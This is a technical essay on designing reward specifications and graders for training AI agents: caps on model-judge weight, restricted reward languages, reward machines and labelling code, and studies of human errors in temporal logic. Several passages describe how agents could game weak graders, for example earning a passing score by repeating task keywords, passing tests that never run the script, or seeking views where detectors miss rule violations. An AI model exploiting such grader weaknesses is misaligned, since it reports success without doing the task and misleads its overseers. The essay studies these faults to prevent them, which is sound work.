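S = (1 − w)D + wJ

where D is the result of the deterministic checks and J is the judge's verdict, both between 0 and 1. One attempt is certain to score higher than another, whatever the judge decides, only if its lead in D exceeds w/(1 − w). For w = 0.1, a lead of more than 0.11 is enough. For w = 0.25, it takes more than a third. At w = 0.5 the required lead exceeds 1, which no attempt can have. With a judge's share of half or more, an attempt that passes every deterministic check has no guarantee of beating one that fails them all.

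Some benchmarks stay well below that point. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 software engineering tasks, of which only ten use a judge. The judge accounts for 2% to 25% of the weight in each of those ten tasks, and for 0.85% of the weight of the whole benchmark.

Designers can also restrict what they ask the judge. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the evidence, such as whether an image shows a particular feature, and code combines the answers into a score. This makes each verdict easier for a human expert to check, but it does not limit the judge's share of the score. *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) uses a judge only for qualities that deterministic evidence does not cover, such as the coherence of a report. This rule also sets no limit on the judge's influence.

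### How ClawEnvKit restricts its task files

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a restricted language with an explicit cap on the judge. It generates environments for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate email, calendars, files and other services. The system produced 1,040 environments for about $80 in language-model fees.

Each environment has a written task, the tools the agent may use, and a list of weighted scoring components. A language model writes these into a YAML file, along with the starting data and safety rules. The model chooses from 15 types of check and fills in their fields rather than writing grading code.

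| Evidence | Types of check | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the agent's calls to services | 6 | Which actions the agent called, how often, in what order and with what values |
| The agent's final message | 4 | Required or forbidden words, a text pattern, a minimum length |
| Files and commands | 4 | Whether a file exists or has the expected contents, whether a shell command returns the expected code, whether a test suite passes |
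| A language model's verdict | 1 | How well the output meets a written rubric |

In one task, the agent must look up the week's meetings and send reminders to attendees from outside the company. Three components, worth 40% of the score, check that it listed the events, searched the contacts and sent email. Another 20% depends on whether the agent's summary mentions certain names, and a judge decides the remaining 40%. The judge sees a summary of the agent's actual calls, so it can avoid rewarding actions the agent described but didn't take.

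Before accepting a file, a validator runs 12 structural checks. It rejects a file if, for example, a required field is missing, the weights do not add up to about 1, it names a tool that does not exist, or the task refers to a file that nobody supplied. Each file must have at least three scoring components and one safety rule. The judge may decide at most 55% of the score for tasks that use services and 65% for tasks that depend on files. Further checks test whether the file covers everything the user asked for and whether the task is feasible. If a file fails, the system generates a new one, up to three times, and then drops the task.

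The validator also looks for contradictions between safety rules and scoring rules. Suppose a user asks for an agent that tidies a calendar, and the generated file awards 20% of the score for calling the action "delete_event" while a safety rule forbids that action. An agent that deletes a meeting scores zero for breaking the safety rule, and one that doesn't can earn at most 80%. An agent trained on this file would learn never to do part of what the user asked.

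The validator can find this conflict because both rules name the action in a fixed field. It collects the forbidden actions in one set and the required actions in another, and rejects the file if the sets overlap. Another check requires every tool name to match the service's official list, so the same action cannot appear as "delete_event" in one rule and "remove_event" in the other. In a Python grader, the same contradiction might be spread across two functions and several conditions, and by Rice's theorem no procedure could find every such case.

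The guarantee covers only what the fields express. If the scoring rule is the judge rubric "cancelled meetings no longer appear in the calendar", the two sets do not overlap and the file passes this check. Giving the judge more of the scoring therefore leaves the validator less of the file to compare.

### Where the ClawEnvKit budget falls short

Li and colleagues describe the 55% cap as ensuring that most of every score is deterministic. A cap of 55% cannot do that alone, but the final score has another part:

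score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Safety is 0 if the agent breaks a safety rule and 1 otherwise. Completion is the weighted sum of the scoring components, including the judge. Robustness is the share of injected service errors from which the agent recovered, or 1 if there were none. The judge can therefore account for at most 44% of the final score (0.8 × 55%) for tasks with services and 52% (0.8 × 65%) for tasks with files.

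The robustness term adds almost nothing to the comparison between agents, because every model and agent program in the published results scored 100% on it. On a task with services where the judge has its full 55% of completion, a safe and robust attempt that passes all the deterministic checks but gets 0 from the judge scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56, while one that fails all those checks but gets 1 from the judge scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.64.

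The cap also does little to reduce use of the judge. The generating model's instructions specify a judge's share of 40–60%, and the three tasks Li and colleagues print in detail give it 40%, 45% and 50%. If a call to the judge fails, the software assigns a score of 0.5, so a network error can give an attempt up to 22% of the final score on a task with services.

Two of the deterministic check types, one that runs a shell command and one that runs a test suite, are escape hatches with no cap of their own. Because a shell command can start any program, a file could base its whole score on three commands that run Python graders and still use none of its budget for the judge. The validator could then determine little about how the task is scored. Li and colleagues' summary of how they score file tasks mentions keywords, file checks and the judge, so such files may be rare.

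Test suites can also be unreliable. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to audit three collections of synthetic environments that score agents with test suites. GPT-5.4 judged the tests too weak in 40.4% of the environments in one collection, 51.4% in another and 67.2% in the third, meaning that an attempt could pass without solving the task. In one example, the agent had to write a script that generates a report, but the tests never ran the script and only checked the finished report for certain lines.

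These percentages depend on a model's labels. A second model independently judged 120 of the environments. The two models agreed on whether an environment was defective in 83.3% of cases, but they chose the same one of eight labels in only 22.5%. The audit is therefore better evidence that many environments have faults than of how many have weak tests.

A database task from ClawEnvKit shows how weak even the simplest checks can be. After a crash corrupts a database, the agent must restore it from its WAL journal (a log of recent changes), check the data's integrity and report the results. The table compares the weights with what an agent would earn by only repeating the task description, if the judge gives it no credit.

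| Scoring component | Weight | Credit for repeating the task |
|---|---|---|
| The report mentions "WAL", "journal" and "recovery" | 35% | 35% |
| The report mentions "checkpoint" and "integrity" | 10% | 5% |
| A file called "recovered.db" exists | 5% | 0% |
| The judge finds that the agent followed the procedure and reported the results | 50% | 0% |

All three words in the first row appear in the task description, and so does "integrity". The agent would get a completion score of 0.40. The task uses no services, so no errors occur and robustness is 1. The final score would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.52, just above the default pass threshold of 0.5.

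This file stays within the budget because the judge decides 50% of completion and the limit is 65%. But the judge is the only component that tests whether the agent recovered anything, apart from the 5% given for a file that could be empty. A shell command that counts the records in the recovered database would be a much better test than a list of words. Here the designer needed more of an uncapped construct, and a tighter limit on the judge might only have added weight to the keywords.

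A cap on the model judge assumes that the other checks are more trustworthy, and the evidence for this is mixed. In *OpenComputer* (2026), hard-coded checks that read the application's state agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 attempts at computer tasks, while a model judge agreed on 95. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that its combination of rules and judgement detected. The benchmark has 125 rules about forbidden actions, which cover 86 of its 300 tasks, and a program can check them against the log.

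*VeriCUA* (2026) reports less favourable results. Automatically generated checks wrongly passed 16.9% of failed attempts on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, compared with 15.4% for a model judge. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the figures were 25.9% and 27.9%. The generated checks were slightly more accurate overall, but they offered little extra protection against rewarding failure. A language model also generates ClawEnvKit's checks, so they may have the same weakness.

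### What ClawEnvKit's own evaluation measured

Li and colleagues report that their environments are more coherent than *Claw-Eval*'s. They generated one new task for each of the 104 tasks then in *Claw-Eval*, and a model judge rated, from 0 to 1, how well the task, the tools and the scoring fit together. ClawEnvKit averaged 0.59 and *Claw-Eval* 0.51.

They attribute the difference to the format. ClawEnvKit lists its tools and scoring components in the file, while *Claw-Eval* kept its scoring rules in grader code that the judge could not inspect directly. The result therefore supports the W3C's argument for weak languages, that a restricted file is easier for another program to read. It gives little reason to think that ClawEnvKit's scoring rules are better. Testing that would require showing the judge *Claw-Eval*'s code or having human experts rate both sets of graders.

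Li and colleagues also looked for grading errors. They inspected the 52 attempts in which an agent made at least ten tool calls but scored below 0.4, and found no valid solution that the grader had rejected. In 43 attempts the agent had used a wrong parameter name, in five it had failed to retry after an injected error, and in four it had made some other mistake.

This is useful evidence against one kind of error, at least among attempts with many tool calls. But the selection could not reveal attempts that scored well without doing the task, such as a recovery report that only repeats the right words. Scoring errors of that kind are particularly harmful in training because they reward the agent for failing.

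### What makes a budget binding

ClawEnvKit's software computes the judge's share of the score and rejects any file that exceeds the cap. But the cap covers only one check type by name, and two others can run arbitrary programs. A stricter validator would place every construct that runs general-purpose code or calls a model under one shared budget, and would compute the tier from the file's contents, as Unified Planning does with its flags. A designer could still count database records with a shell command, but the file would show how much of the score depends on it.

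The team should set the cap according to the guarantee it wants. Suppose it wants no attempt to pass on the judge's verdict alone. In ClawEnvKit, an attempt that fails every deterministic check can still get 0.2 from robustness, and the pass mark is 0.5, so the judge's share of the final score would have to stay below 0.3. That is 37.5% of completion, well below the current 55% and 65%. Alternatively, the team could make the essential checks compulsory. Vrdoljak and colleagues let authors mark a criterion as a "blocker", which keeps the score below full credit (at 0.6, for example) if the attempt fails it. They also use "gates", such as a requirement to leave the repository's own tests untouched, and an attempt that fails a gate scores zero.

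A limit on the judge helps only if the remaining checks reject bad work, and a team can test this before releasing a task. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the build fails unless the reference solution scores 1 and both the untouched code and a comment-only change score 0. ClawEnvKit's formula would fail this test, because an agent that does nothing breaks no safety rules and meets no errors, so it receives at least 0.2. Many *ExpertCrowd-SWE* tasks also come with trial solutions that the grader must classify correctly. These include valid alternatives for 35 tasks, attempts to cheat for 30, and lazy or empty changes for 42.

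Other teams run similar tests on generated environments. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) requires the grader to distinguish a valid result from incomplete, malformed and untouched ones. *POSEIDON* (2026) audits scientific tasks and requires each grader to reject at least two wrong outputs, including a plausible one where possible. In that audit, 573 of 600 environments met all the criteria. Such tests cover only the failures somebody thought to try, unlike a search through every configuration of a small machine. But they also work for shell commands and judges, where such a search is impossible.

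A team that raises the cap whenever a task reaches it doesn't really have a budget, but refusing to raise it can create a lot of work when a task has to move to another tier. The figures are still useful to record, because reviewers who have time to read only ten specifications out of a thousand can start with those that give the most weight to commands and judges.

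## Whether a weak reward language removes power or moves it into the labelling code

A tier or a budget covers only the part of a specification that designers write in the reward language. ARM-FM's reward machines, for example, depended on Python functions to recognise events. Suppose a designer writes a reward machine M and a labelling function L, which turns a history h into a sequence of labels L(h). The agent's reward is then M(L(h)). The checks for reward machines quantify over label sequences, so they establish facts about M alone. One objection to weak reward languages is therefore that M and L together can be as hard to analyse as any program if L is unrestricted code.

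Any reward program that returns only 0 or 1 can be turned into a labelling function that outputs the event "pay" whenever the program would have returned 1. A machine with a single state that gives a reward of 1 for "pay" then reproduces the program exactly. We therefore can't infer the power of the whole specification from the machine's tier unless the labels are also restricted.

The usual definition gives the labelling function only a single step (s, a, s′) as input, so the function can perform any computation on that step but cannot remember earlier ones. Python does not enforce this restriction.

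### A counter in the labelling code

In the A-B-C task, Bester and colleagues use a labelling function that only reports letters, and the machine does the counting. A designer who wants to stay in a lower tier could write this instead, and have the training software call it after every step:

```python
count, seen_b = 0, False

def label(letter):
    global count, seen_b
    if letter == "A":
        count += 1
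    elif letter == "B":
        seen_b = True
    elif letter == "C" and seen_b:
        count -= 1
        if count == 0:
            return {"counts match"}
    return set()
```

The machine now needs only two states. In the first, the event "counts match" gives a reward of 1 and moves the machine to the second, which ends the task. This is a valid reward machine, although no reward machine using only the events A, B and C can express the task. Every question about this machine is easy to answer, but the answers concern only whether "counts match" has occurred.

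The code also has a serious error, which is that it doesn't reset the two variables when a new episode begins. After the agent's first success, "count" is back at 0 but "seen_b" is still true. In the next episode, the agent can visit A once and C once and collect the full reward before B has appeared. If a colleague corrects the code, the old and new specifications will still pass the equivalence test, because their machines are identical. This error could not arise if the counter were in the machine, because the machine starts every episode in u₀ with its counter at zero.

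Moving the counter into the labelling code can also make the task harder to learn. The agent observes its position and the letter there, and the two-state machine gives it no further information until the task is over, so between letters it cannot tell whether B has already appeared. Knowing the exact count matters less. When Varricchione and colleagues trained agents on this task with a pushdown reward machine, an agent that saw only the top of the stack learned it, while one that saw the whole stack did not. Both could see the machine's state, which records whether B has occurred.

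### Guards over raw states

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object to labelling functions on practical grounds. A labelling function has to be general enough to support many tasks, yet specific enough for each one. Its designers must either keep extending it or plan for every possible task from the start, and Krug and Neider consider both options hard to use. A reward machine cannot express even a Markov reward for reaching a certain position without a label for that position. Most existing environments do not output labels.

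Their symbolic reward machines do without labels. Each transition has a guard, which is a formula about the raw state, and the machine takes the transition whose guard the new state satisfies. In an office world with coordinates x and y, the guard for entering a room might be

5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6

Krug and Neider write their guards in linear real arithmetic, whose formulas compare weighted sums of variables and combine the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not".

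A valid machine must be deterministic and complete. It is deterministic if no state of the environment satisfies the guards of two transitions that lead from one machine state to different ones, and complete if every possible input satisfies some guard. If two such transitions have the guards x ≤ 5 and x ≥ 5, the machine is complete but not deterministic, because x = 5 satisfies both. A solver detects this by checking whether both guards can be true together, and it tests completeness by checking whether every input satisfies at least one guard. Krug and Neider therefore require a logic in which both checks are decidable. Linear real arithmetic qualifies, but a logic that combined arithmetic with sines would not.

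Decidable guards allow the earlier comparison of two reward machines to cover raw states. For each pair of machine states, a program takes one guard from each machine and uses the solver to check whether any raw state satisfies both. If one does, the program compares the rewards and records the next pair of machine states. Two machines with four states each and three guards per state need at most 16 × 9 = 144 checks. The result covers every sequence of raw states, including some that the environment may never produce.

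This restriction does remove power from the language, and the designer finds out straight away. A linear formula can describe a box or any other shape with flat sides, but it can only approximate a circle, such as the area within one metre of the door. Linear formulas over thousands of pixel values are also impractical for recognising a cup of coffee. The machine still cannot express the A-B-C task, because it has finitely many states.

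An earlier proposal by Zhou and Li, also called symbolic reward machines, lacks this advantage because its guards and rewards can depend on the entire history. Krug and Neider point out that suitable reward functions of this kind make the machine unnecessary in theory.

Krug and Neider tested their version on two tasks in the office world and one with a car between two mountains. The car had to climb the right-hand mountain, return to the middle and almost stop, then climb the left-hand mountain. In the office world, learning from guards gave exactly the same results as learning from labels when the random seeds were the same. They expected this because each guard does the job of one label. Agents learned the best policy when positions were whole numbers, and good but not optimal policies when positions were continuous. Ordinary deep Q-learning did worse, even though it was given the last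 100 states.

Krug and Neider also had a program infer the machine from the rewards the environment gave. This can only recover a specification already built into the environment, but it shows how precisely an error in a guard can be described. In the continuous office world, the inferred boundaries of one room were wrong by at most about 0.002 of the room's width. Because both the true and the inferred guards were formulas, they could state exactly which positions the inferred machine misclassified.

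### Trained models as detectors

When the agent sees only images, a trained model usually has to detect the events. In RM-VLM, Parac, Ardon and colleagues ask Gemma-4-31B, an open model that accepts text and images, one question per event, such as whether the drawer is open. They then train a small network to reproduce its answers, because calling the large model at every step would be too slow.

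The model's labels were 99.6% accurate in GeoGrid, a grid world with red, green and blue circles and triangles. In a simulated robot scene, overall accuracy fell to 85.7% and varied widely between events. The last column shows the accuracy of a detector that always outputs "no".

| Event | True in this share of frames | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% | 48.2% |
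| Window unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% | 45.5% |
| Cube in drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 63.9% |

The detector for an open window was worse than no detector. When the task was to close the drawer and the window and then lock both, agents trained with the model's labels succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% for agents trained with true labels. On the other three tasks in the scene, including one that required opening the window, the model's labels worked about as well as the true ones. A second learning algorithm, trained on the same faulty reward, completed the closing task 92% of the time.

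RM-VLM handles many labelling errors because it keeps a probability for each machine state and updates these probabilities using the detector's known error rates and a description of which labels can occur together. For example, every red object in GeoGrid is also a circle or a triangle. In Parac and colleagues' worked example, the detector finds 90% of true events and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The probability that the agent has reached a red object is then only about 0.06 if the detector outputs "red" alone, but 0.84 if it outputs both "red" and "circle".

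Parac and colleagues flipped correct GeoGrid labels at random to measure the effect of labelling errors. The task was to visit all six objects in a fixed order of colours.

| Labels flipped | Episodes with a wrong machine state | Success when the agent trusts every label | Success with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |

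The second column assumes that the agent trusts every label. Small error rates matter because each episode contains many labels. The recorded GeoGrid episodes last about 47 steps on average, with five labels per step, so a flip rate of 0.5% produces roughly one wrong label per episode. Most wrong labels do not change the machine's state, but one that does can affect everything that follows.

Random flips are also easier to handle than the errors of real detectors, which tend to repeat. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining robot that estimates a 30% chance that a certain cell contains gold. If the software treats each dig in that cell as independent, the estimated probability that the robot has found gold after k digs is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 51% after two digs and 83% after five. But the cell either contains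 gold or it doesn't, so the correct figure stays at 30%. In the paper's experiments, robots that used this method dug in the same cell repeatedly. In another task, a cleaning robot often stayed in the entrance hall while its estimated probability that the kitchen was clean kept rising.

The method that worked best trains a network to predict the machine's state directly from everything the agent has observed. It did about as well as an agent with access to the true labels. But Li and colleagues note that this network is specific to one machine, so a new task needs a new network. The network also has to keep track of what has happened so far, which the machine was meant to do, so the memory has again moved below the boundary.

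### Proofs about a machine with unreliable labels

Suppose a reviewer proves that a reward machine never gives a reward for a delivery if the robot has broken a decoration. If the detector is unreliable, the proof is still correct, but only in the sense that the machine never gives a reward if the detector has reported a broken decoration, so whether this protects the decorations depends on the detector.

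If the rate of labelling errors is known, the proof limits how often an episode can earn the reward while breaking the rule. This can happen only when at least one label in the episode is wrong, so if 2% of episodes contain a wrong label, at most 2% of all episodes can be rewarded violations. The share among rewarded episodes can be higher. If only 10% of episodes earn the reward, up to a fifth of those could be violations.

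The 2% figure also applies only to the behaviour it was measured on. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so an agent that finds a camera angle from which the detector misses broken decorations may learn to use that angle. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), which trains detectors from labelled recordings, warns that wrong labels can break the match between a formal specification and what people intended, and that an attacker could craft inputs to cause such errors.

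Label errors can also corrupt the reward machine if a program infers it from experience. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes a method that gives less weight to uncertain recordings when it infers a machine. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents with handwritten machines.

### The case for small, reusable detectors

Defenders of reward machines can reply that the kind of labelling code matters. A detector for "red" is simple, many tasks can share it, and a team can test it separately. Every check described earlier still works on the machine that combines such detectors.

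*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* provides evidence for this reply. Li and colleagues trained five detectors for GeoGrid from 5,000 recordings of random movement, and eleven for a robot with two drawers and three boxes from 350 recordings in which a person steered the robot. A handwritten labelling function supplied the correct labels for these recordings. Agents then learned seven tasks using only the rewards that the detectors and a reward machine generated. In GeoGrid, they averaged between 0.94 and 1 on the three tasks where the maximum was 1. The robot also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although none of the recordings involved handling more than one box.

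For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a network on the same recordings to predict the reward for each whole task. Agents trained on its predictions failed every task. In the robot environment, the network predicted large rewards for behaviour that earned almost none. This is a fairly strong result for small detectors, since the network's designers knew the seven tasks in advance. The result favours combining small detectors over training a single model. It does not show that reward machines work better than Python programs, because Li and colleagues did not test handwritten reward programs.

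Separate tests can also locate a fault. Parac and colleagues' figures point to the window detector, whereas a low success rate on the whole task could have many causes. Their version of GeoGrid has 64 cells and ten fixed layouts, so the model can receive at most 640 different images, and a team could test each detector on all of them. The "counts match" code can't be tested exhaustively in this way because its output depends on the whole episode. With four possible inputs per step (A, B, C or no letter), there are about 10¹² sequences of twenty steps.

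RM-VLM prompts a language model to choose the events but forbids events that count things, on the ground that the reward machine keeps track of progress. This rule bars counters from the labelling code, and Parac and colleagues therefore list counting among the things their method cannot express. In a separate test, a program compared each generated machine with an expert's on sequences of up to 15 labels. All 120 machines matched when the events came from the expert. When the model chose the events, 114 matched and the other six were malformed. The training experiments used the experts' machines and events.

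Testing detectors one at a time does not reveal that their errors repeat, as in the gold mine, or cover views that only a trained agent would seek out. The reply also fails if designers write new detectors for each task, because each detector then needs its own tests.

### A test for relocated power

A team can find out whether a weak reward language has removed power or moved it into the labelling code by measuring that code. Useful measures are the number of lines, the memory the code keeps between steps, and the number of task-specific labels. A label is task-specific if its code has to change when the task's rule changes, for example if the new rule in the A-B-C task is to visit C twice as often as A.

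| Specification | Code below the boundary | Memory between steps | Task-specific labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C, counter in the machine | 2 lines | None | 0 of 3 |
| A-B-C, counter in the labelling code | 12 lines | An unlimited integer and one bit | 1 of 1 |
| Office world with symbolic guards | None | None | No labels |
| GeoGrid with RM-VLM's detectors | A trained network | None | 0 of 5 |
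| Network that predicts the machine's state | A trained network | A summary of the whole history | All |

The first row assumes a function that returns the current letter. Moving the counter into the labelling code lowers the machine by one tier, but adds ten lines, a memory and a task-specific label to that code.

Lines of code are the crudest of the three measures. A single line can call a model with billions of parameters, so measured error rates are more informative for trained detectors. A line count should also include any library functions that the labelling code calls, or designers could lower the count just by moving code to another file.

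Memory is the most informative measure, and a program can test for it by labelling each step of a recorded episode, then shuffling the steps and labelling them again. A labelling function without memory gives each step the same label in both orders. The "counts match" code fails this test because it outputs its event at the last step of A, A, B, C, C, but never outputs it if both visits to C come first. Shuffling cannot prove that a function has no memory, but it would quickly show that this one does. The software for a tiered language could run the test and reject a specification as a reward machine if its labelling function fails.

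A designer could still pass a check for memory in the labelling function by storing the counter in the environment. If the simulator has a variable that counts visits to A, the labelling function can read it from the current state and needs no memory of its own. A reviewer can look for variables that only the labels or the reward use. If deleting such a variable would leave the rest of the environment's behaviour unchanged, it is part of the reward specification and should be counted as such.

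## Whether easier analysis catches the errors that matter

A specification can pass every check available in its language and still reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a designer wants a robot to bring coffee into the office and leave the door closed. Three kinds of fault can get in the way:

- Broken specification: it requires the door to stay closed throughout and the robot to come in through it, so no behaviour can earn the reward.
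- Implementation error: the design document requires a closed door at the end, but the code checks the door at the start.
- Wrong rule: the designer forgot about the door, so the document and the code agree, and a robot that leaves it open collects the full reward.

A weak language helps most with broken specifications, because a program can find them without information about what the designer wanted. Even this can require a lot of computation. Signal temporal logic (STL), which engineers use widely in industry, extends LTL with numerical measurements and time limits. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficiently checking a set of STL requirements for consistency as an important open problem.

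A program can find an implementation error only by comparing the code with a second version of the rule. If the design document and the code both express the rule as a reward machine, the equivalence test finds any difference and returns a sequence that shows it. If the document is in English, someone has to translate it first and may repeat the error in the code.

An equivalence test cannot find this kind of error in a rule, because both written versions omit the door. It would need a reference that mentions the door, and a designer who could write that reference would already know about the fault. A program can list short sequences that earn the reward so that the designer can look for anything odd. But if the labelling function has no label for the door, the sequences won't show it either. Catching a wrong rule therefore depends largely on how well people read and write specifications.

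### Studies of people using temporal logic

Siu, Leahy and Mann tested this in *STL* (2023) with a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Each of 62 adults saw 30 starting positions, each with an STL specification for the blue team's moves, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. If they answered no, they also had to say whether some plan might lose or no plan could meet the specification. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered yes would have averaged about 50%.

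Participants usually recognized valid specifications but missed it when a specification allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous error for someone reviewing rewards. Translating the formula into English or a decision tree made no significant difference. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 most familiar with them were just as confident when they were wrong. In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) measured an accuracy of 65%. Neither active learning, a standard teaching method, nor active learning with feedback improved accuracy significantly.

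A computer could have answered all of these questions, because the game is finite and "blue wins" is easy to formalise. The task is an inclusion check, which tests whether every plan that meets the specification also wins. The results therefore count against the claim that people can check formal specifications by reading them, but not against the claim that programs can check them. Siu and colleagues also found that, of 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable or made similar claims, none had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

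Writing formulas is harder than reading them. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students and researchers on translating between LTL and English. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) gave similar tests to other groups, most of which also had to handle finite sequences. The first three rows of the table come from the earlier study. The tests differed, so small differences between rows mean little.

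| Group | People | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students on a logic course | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who had used LTL | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students who explained their answers aloud | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Students on a course that uses finite-sequence LTL, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| The same course, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Attendees of a symposium on finite-sequence logics, and possibly colleagues | 24 | 20% | 34% |
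| Embedded-systems students after one lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

In the earlier study, the most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". For example, a person might write "always, if x then y" for a rule that means "always, if x then y from then on". Both formulas are consistent, so a consistency check would not catch the error. Greenman and colleagues could mark many of the students' formulas automatically because they had the correct formulas and could test whether the students' were equivalent.

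Specialists make such mistakes too. Greenman and colleagues describe the formula "(always Red) until not Red" as unsatisfiable. But under the usual definition, the left side of an "until" only has to hold before the right side becomes true, so any sequence that begins with Red off satisfies the formula. The formula would therefore pass a consistency check. A program could still warn the author by replacing "always Red" with "false" and finding that the formula's meaning does not change, which shows that "always Red" has no effect.

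*Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) translates "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened" as "(not activity 2) until activity 1", and calls this correct. But "until" also requires activity 1 to happen eventually, so if neither activity happens, the English rule holds and the formula does not. About half of the 57 logic students misunderstood "until" in the same way.

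The main experiment by Czepa and colleagues is a rare comparison of specification languages. They randomly assigned 215 students to one of three languages and asked them to use it to formalise five rules from lending, surgery and building renovation. The languages were LTL, a query language for streams of events, and a set of fixed patterns, such as "a precedes b", that a program can translate into LTL. Three experts graded how well each answer captured the rule's meaning. The table shows the average scores.

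| Students | LTL | Event queries | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's level | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's level | 31% | 50% | 47% |

The patterns can express less than LTL, yet people used them more accurately. This suggests that a restricted vocabulary can help people write the rule they intend, although even the best group earned only about half marks. At master's level, the difference between patterns and event queries was not statistically significant. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) found the same ranking as at bachelor's level when 216 participants read existing specifications. Neither study included a general-purpose programming language, so we can't tell from them whether people would also use patterns more accurately than Python.

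### Non-experts writing goals and rewards

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared two simpler ways of stating an objective. A goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is in room B". A reward is a table of scores for taking certain actions while certain facts are true. Goals are the weaker language. Anyone can convert a goal into a reward that gives a score for ending the task with those facts true, but some behaviours are optimal under a reward and not under any goal.

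In the main study, 15 people without AI expertise watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the behaviour. Another 15 people received specifications and chose which of three videos matched. Two smaller studies varied the writing task.

| Task | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|
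| Write a specification for a video | 8 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
| Same, with videos that highlight when facts become false | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Same, for the suitcase only, with scores for facts instead of actions | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Choose the video that matches a specification | 42 of 45 | 41 of 45 |

The first row slightly overstates people's success with rewards, because four of the 21 rewards counted as correct also made some other behaviour optimal. Even without those four, people wrote correct rewards more often than correct goals. Most still found goals easier, and writing a reward took them 1.8 times as long as writing a goal.

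The most common mistake was to include an intermediate step in the goal. People listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" because they had seen it happen and the goal language had no place for intermediate steps, even though the robot puts the suitcase down before the end. This made the goal impossible to achieve, which a planner could have detected at once. The weaker language led to more errors here, but it also made the typical error easy to detect. The tasks were small and deterministic, with six or seven facts each, and Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

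### Planted bugs in graders for maths, tool calls and code

Errors in graders can affect training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote graders with deliberate bugs for arithmetic answers, tool calls (requests to other software) in JSON, and short programs. Ray then fuzzed the graders, generating many awkward inputs, and compared each grader with a stricter version. On average, the buggy graders accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray chose the inputs to trigger these bugs, so the rates do not measure how often real graders fail.

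Ray's counts are more useful for finding out which check removes which fault. Ray added checks one at a time and recorded how many wrong answers each removed, so the counts depend partly on the order of the checks. The last column classifies each fault by what a more restricted specification language would have done about it.

| Grader | Check added | Wrong answers removed | Effect of a restricted language |
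|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Answer must follow a marker | 72 | Prevents the fault, if the format has one field for the answer |
| Arithmetic | Tighter numerical comparison | 28 | No difference, since any language can state a loose tolerance |
| Tool calls | Correct tool name | 63 | Exposes the fault, if every file must name the expected tool |
| Tool calls | Correct argument values | 187 | Exposes the fault, if every argument needs an expected value |
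| Tool calls | No unexpected fields | 63 | Prevents the fault, if unlisted fields are always errors |
| Tool calls | No repeated fields, and nothing around the JSON | 124 | Prevents the fault, if the shared parser is strict |
| Programs | Ignore printed text and use returned values | 29 | Prevents the fault, if tests can only list inputs and return values |
| Programs | Hidden tests | 26 | No difference, since a short list of tests is still valid |

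Most of these faults are implementation errors in simple, repetitive code. A restricted language helps because a team writes the parser and the comparison once, and each author only fills in fields. A shared Python library would give much of the same protection if everybody used it, but a restricted language prevents authors from bypassing the shared code.

Restricted formats are less useful when the submissions being graded are programs. No format can reveal which test cases an author forgot, and the correctness of an arbitrary program is undecidable in general. In a separate experiment with 16 incorrect programs, a grader that ran only visible tests and accepted printed text passed all 16, while one with hidden tests and stricter checks passed none.

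Ray also tested math-verify, an existing open-source checker, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right value appeared in the text but not in the required final-answer form. A stricter checker accepted none of these. Ray presents this as a trade-off, because the stricter checker could parse only 76 of the 100 test answers, against 90 for math-verify. But both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers in this set. The stricter checker could well reject some correct answers from real models, which write them in many more forms.

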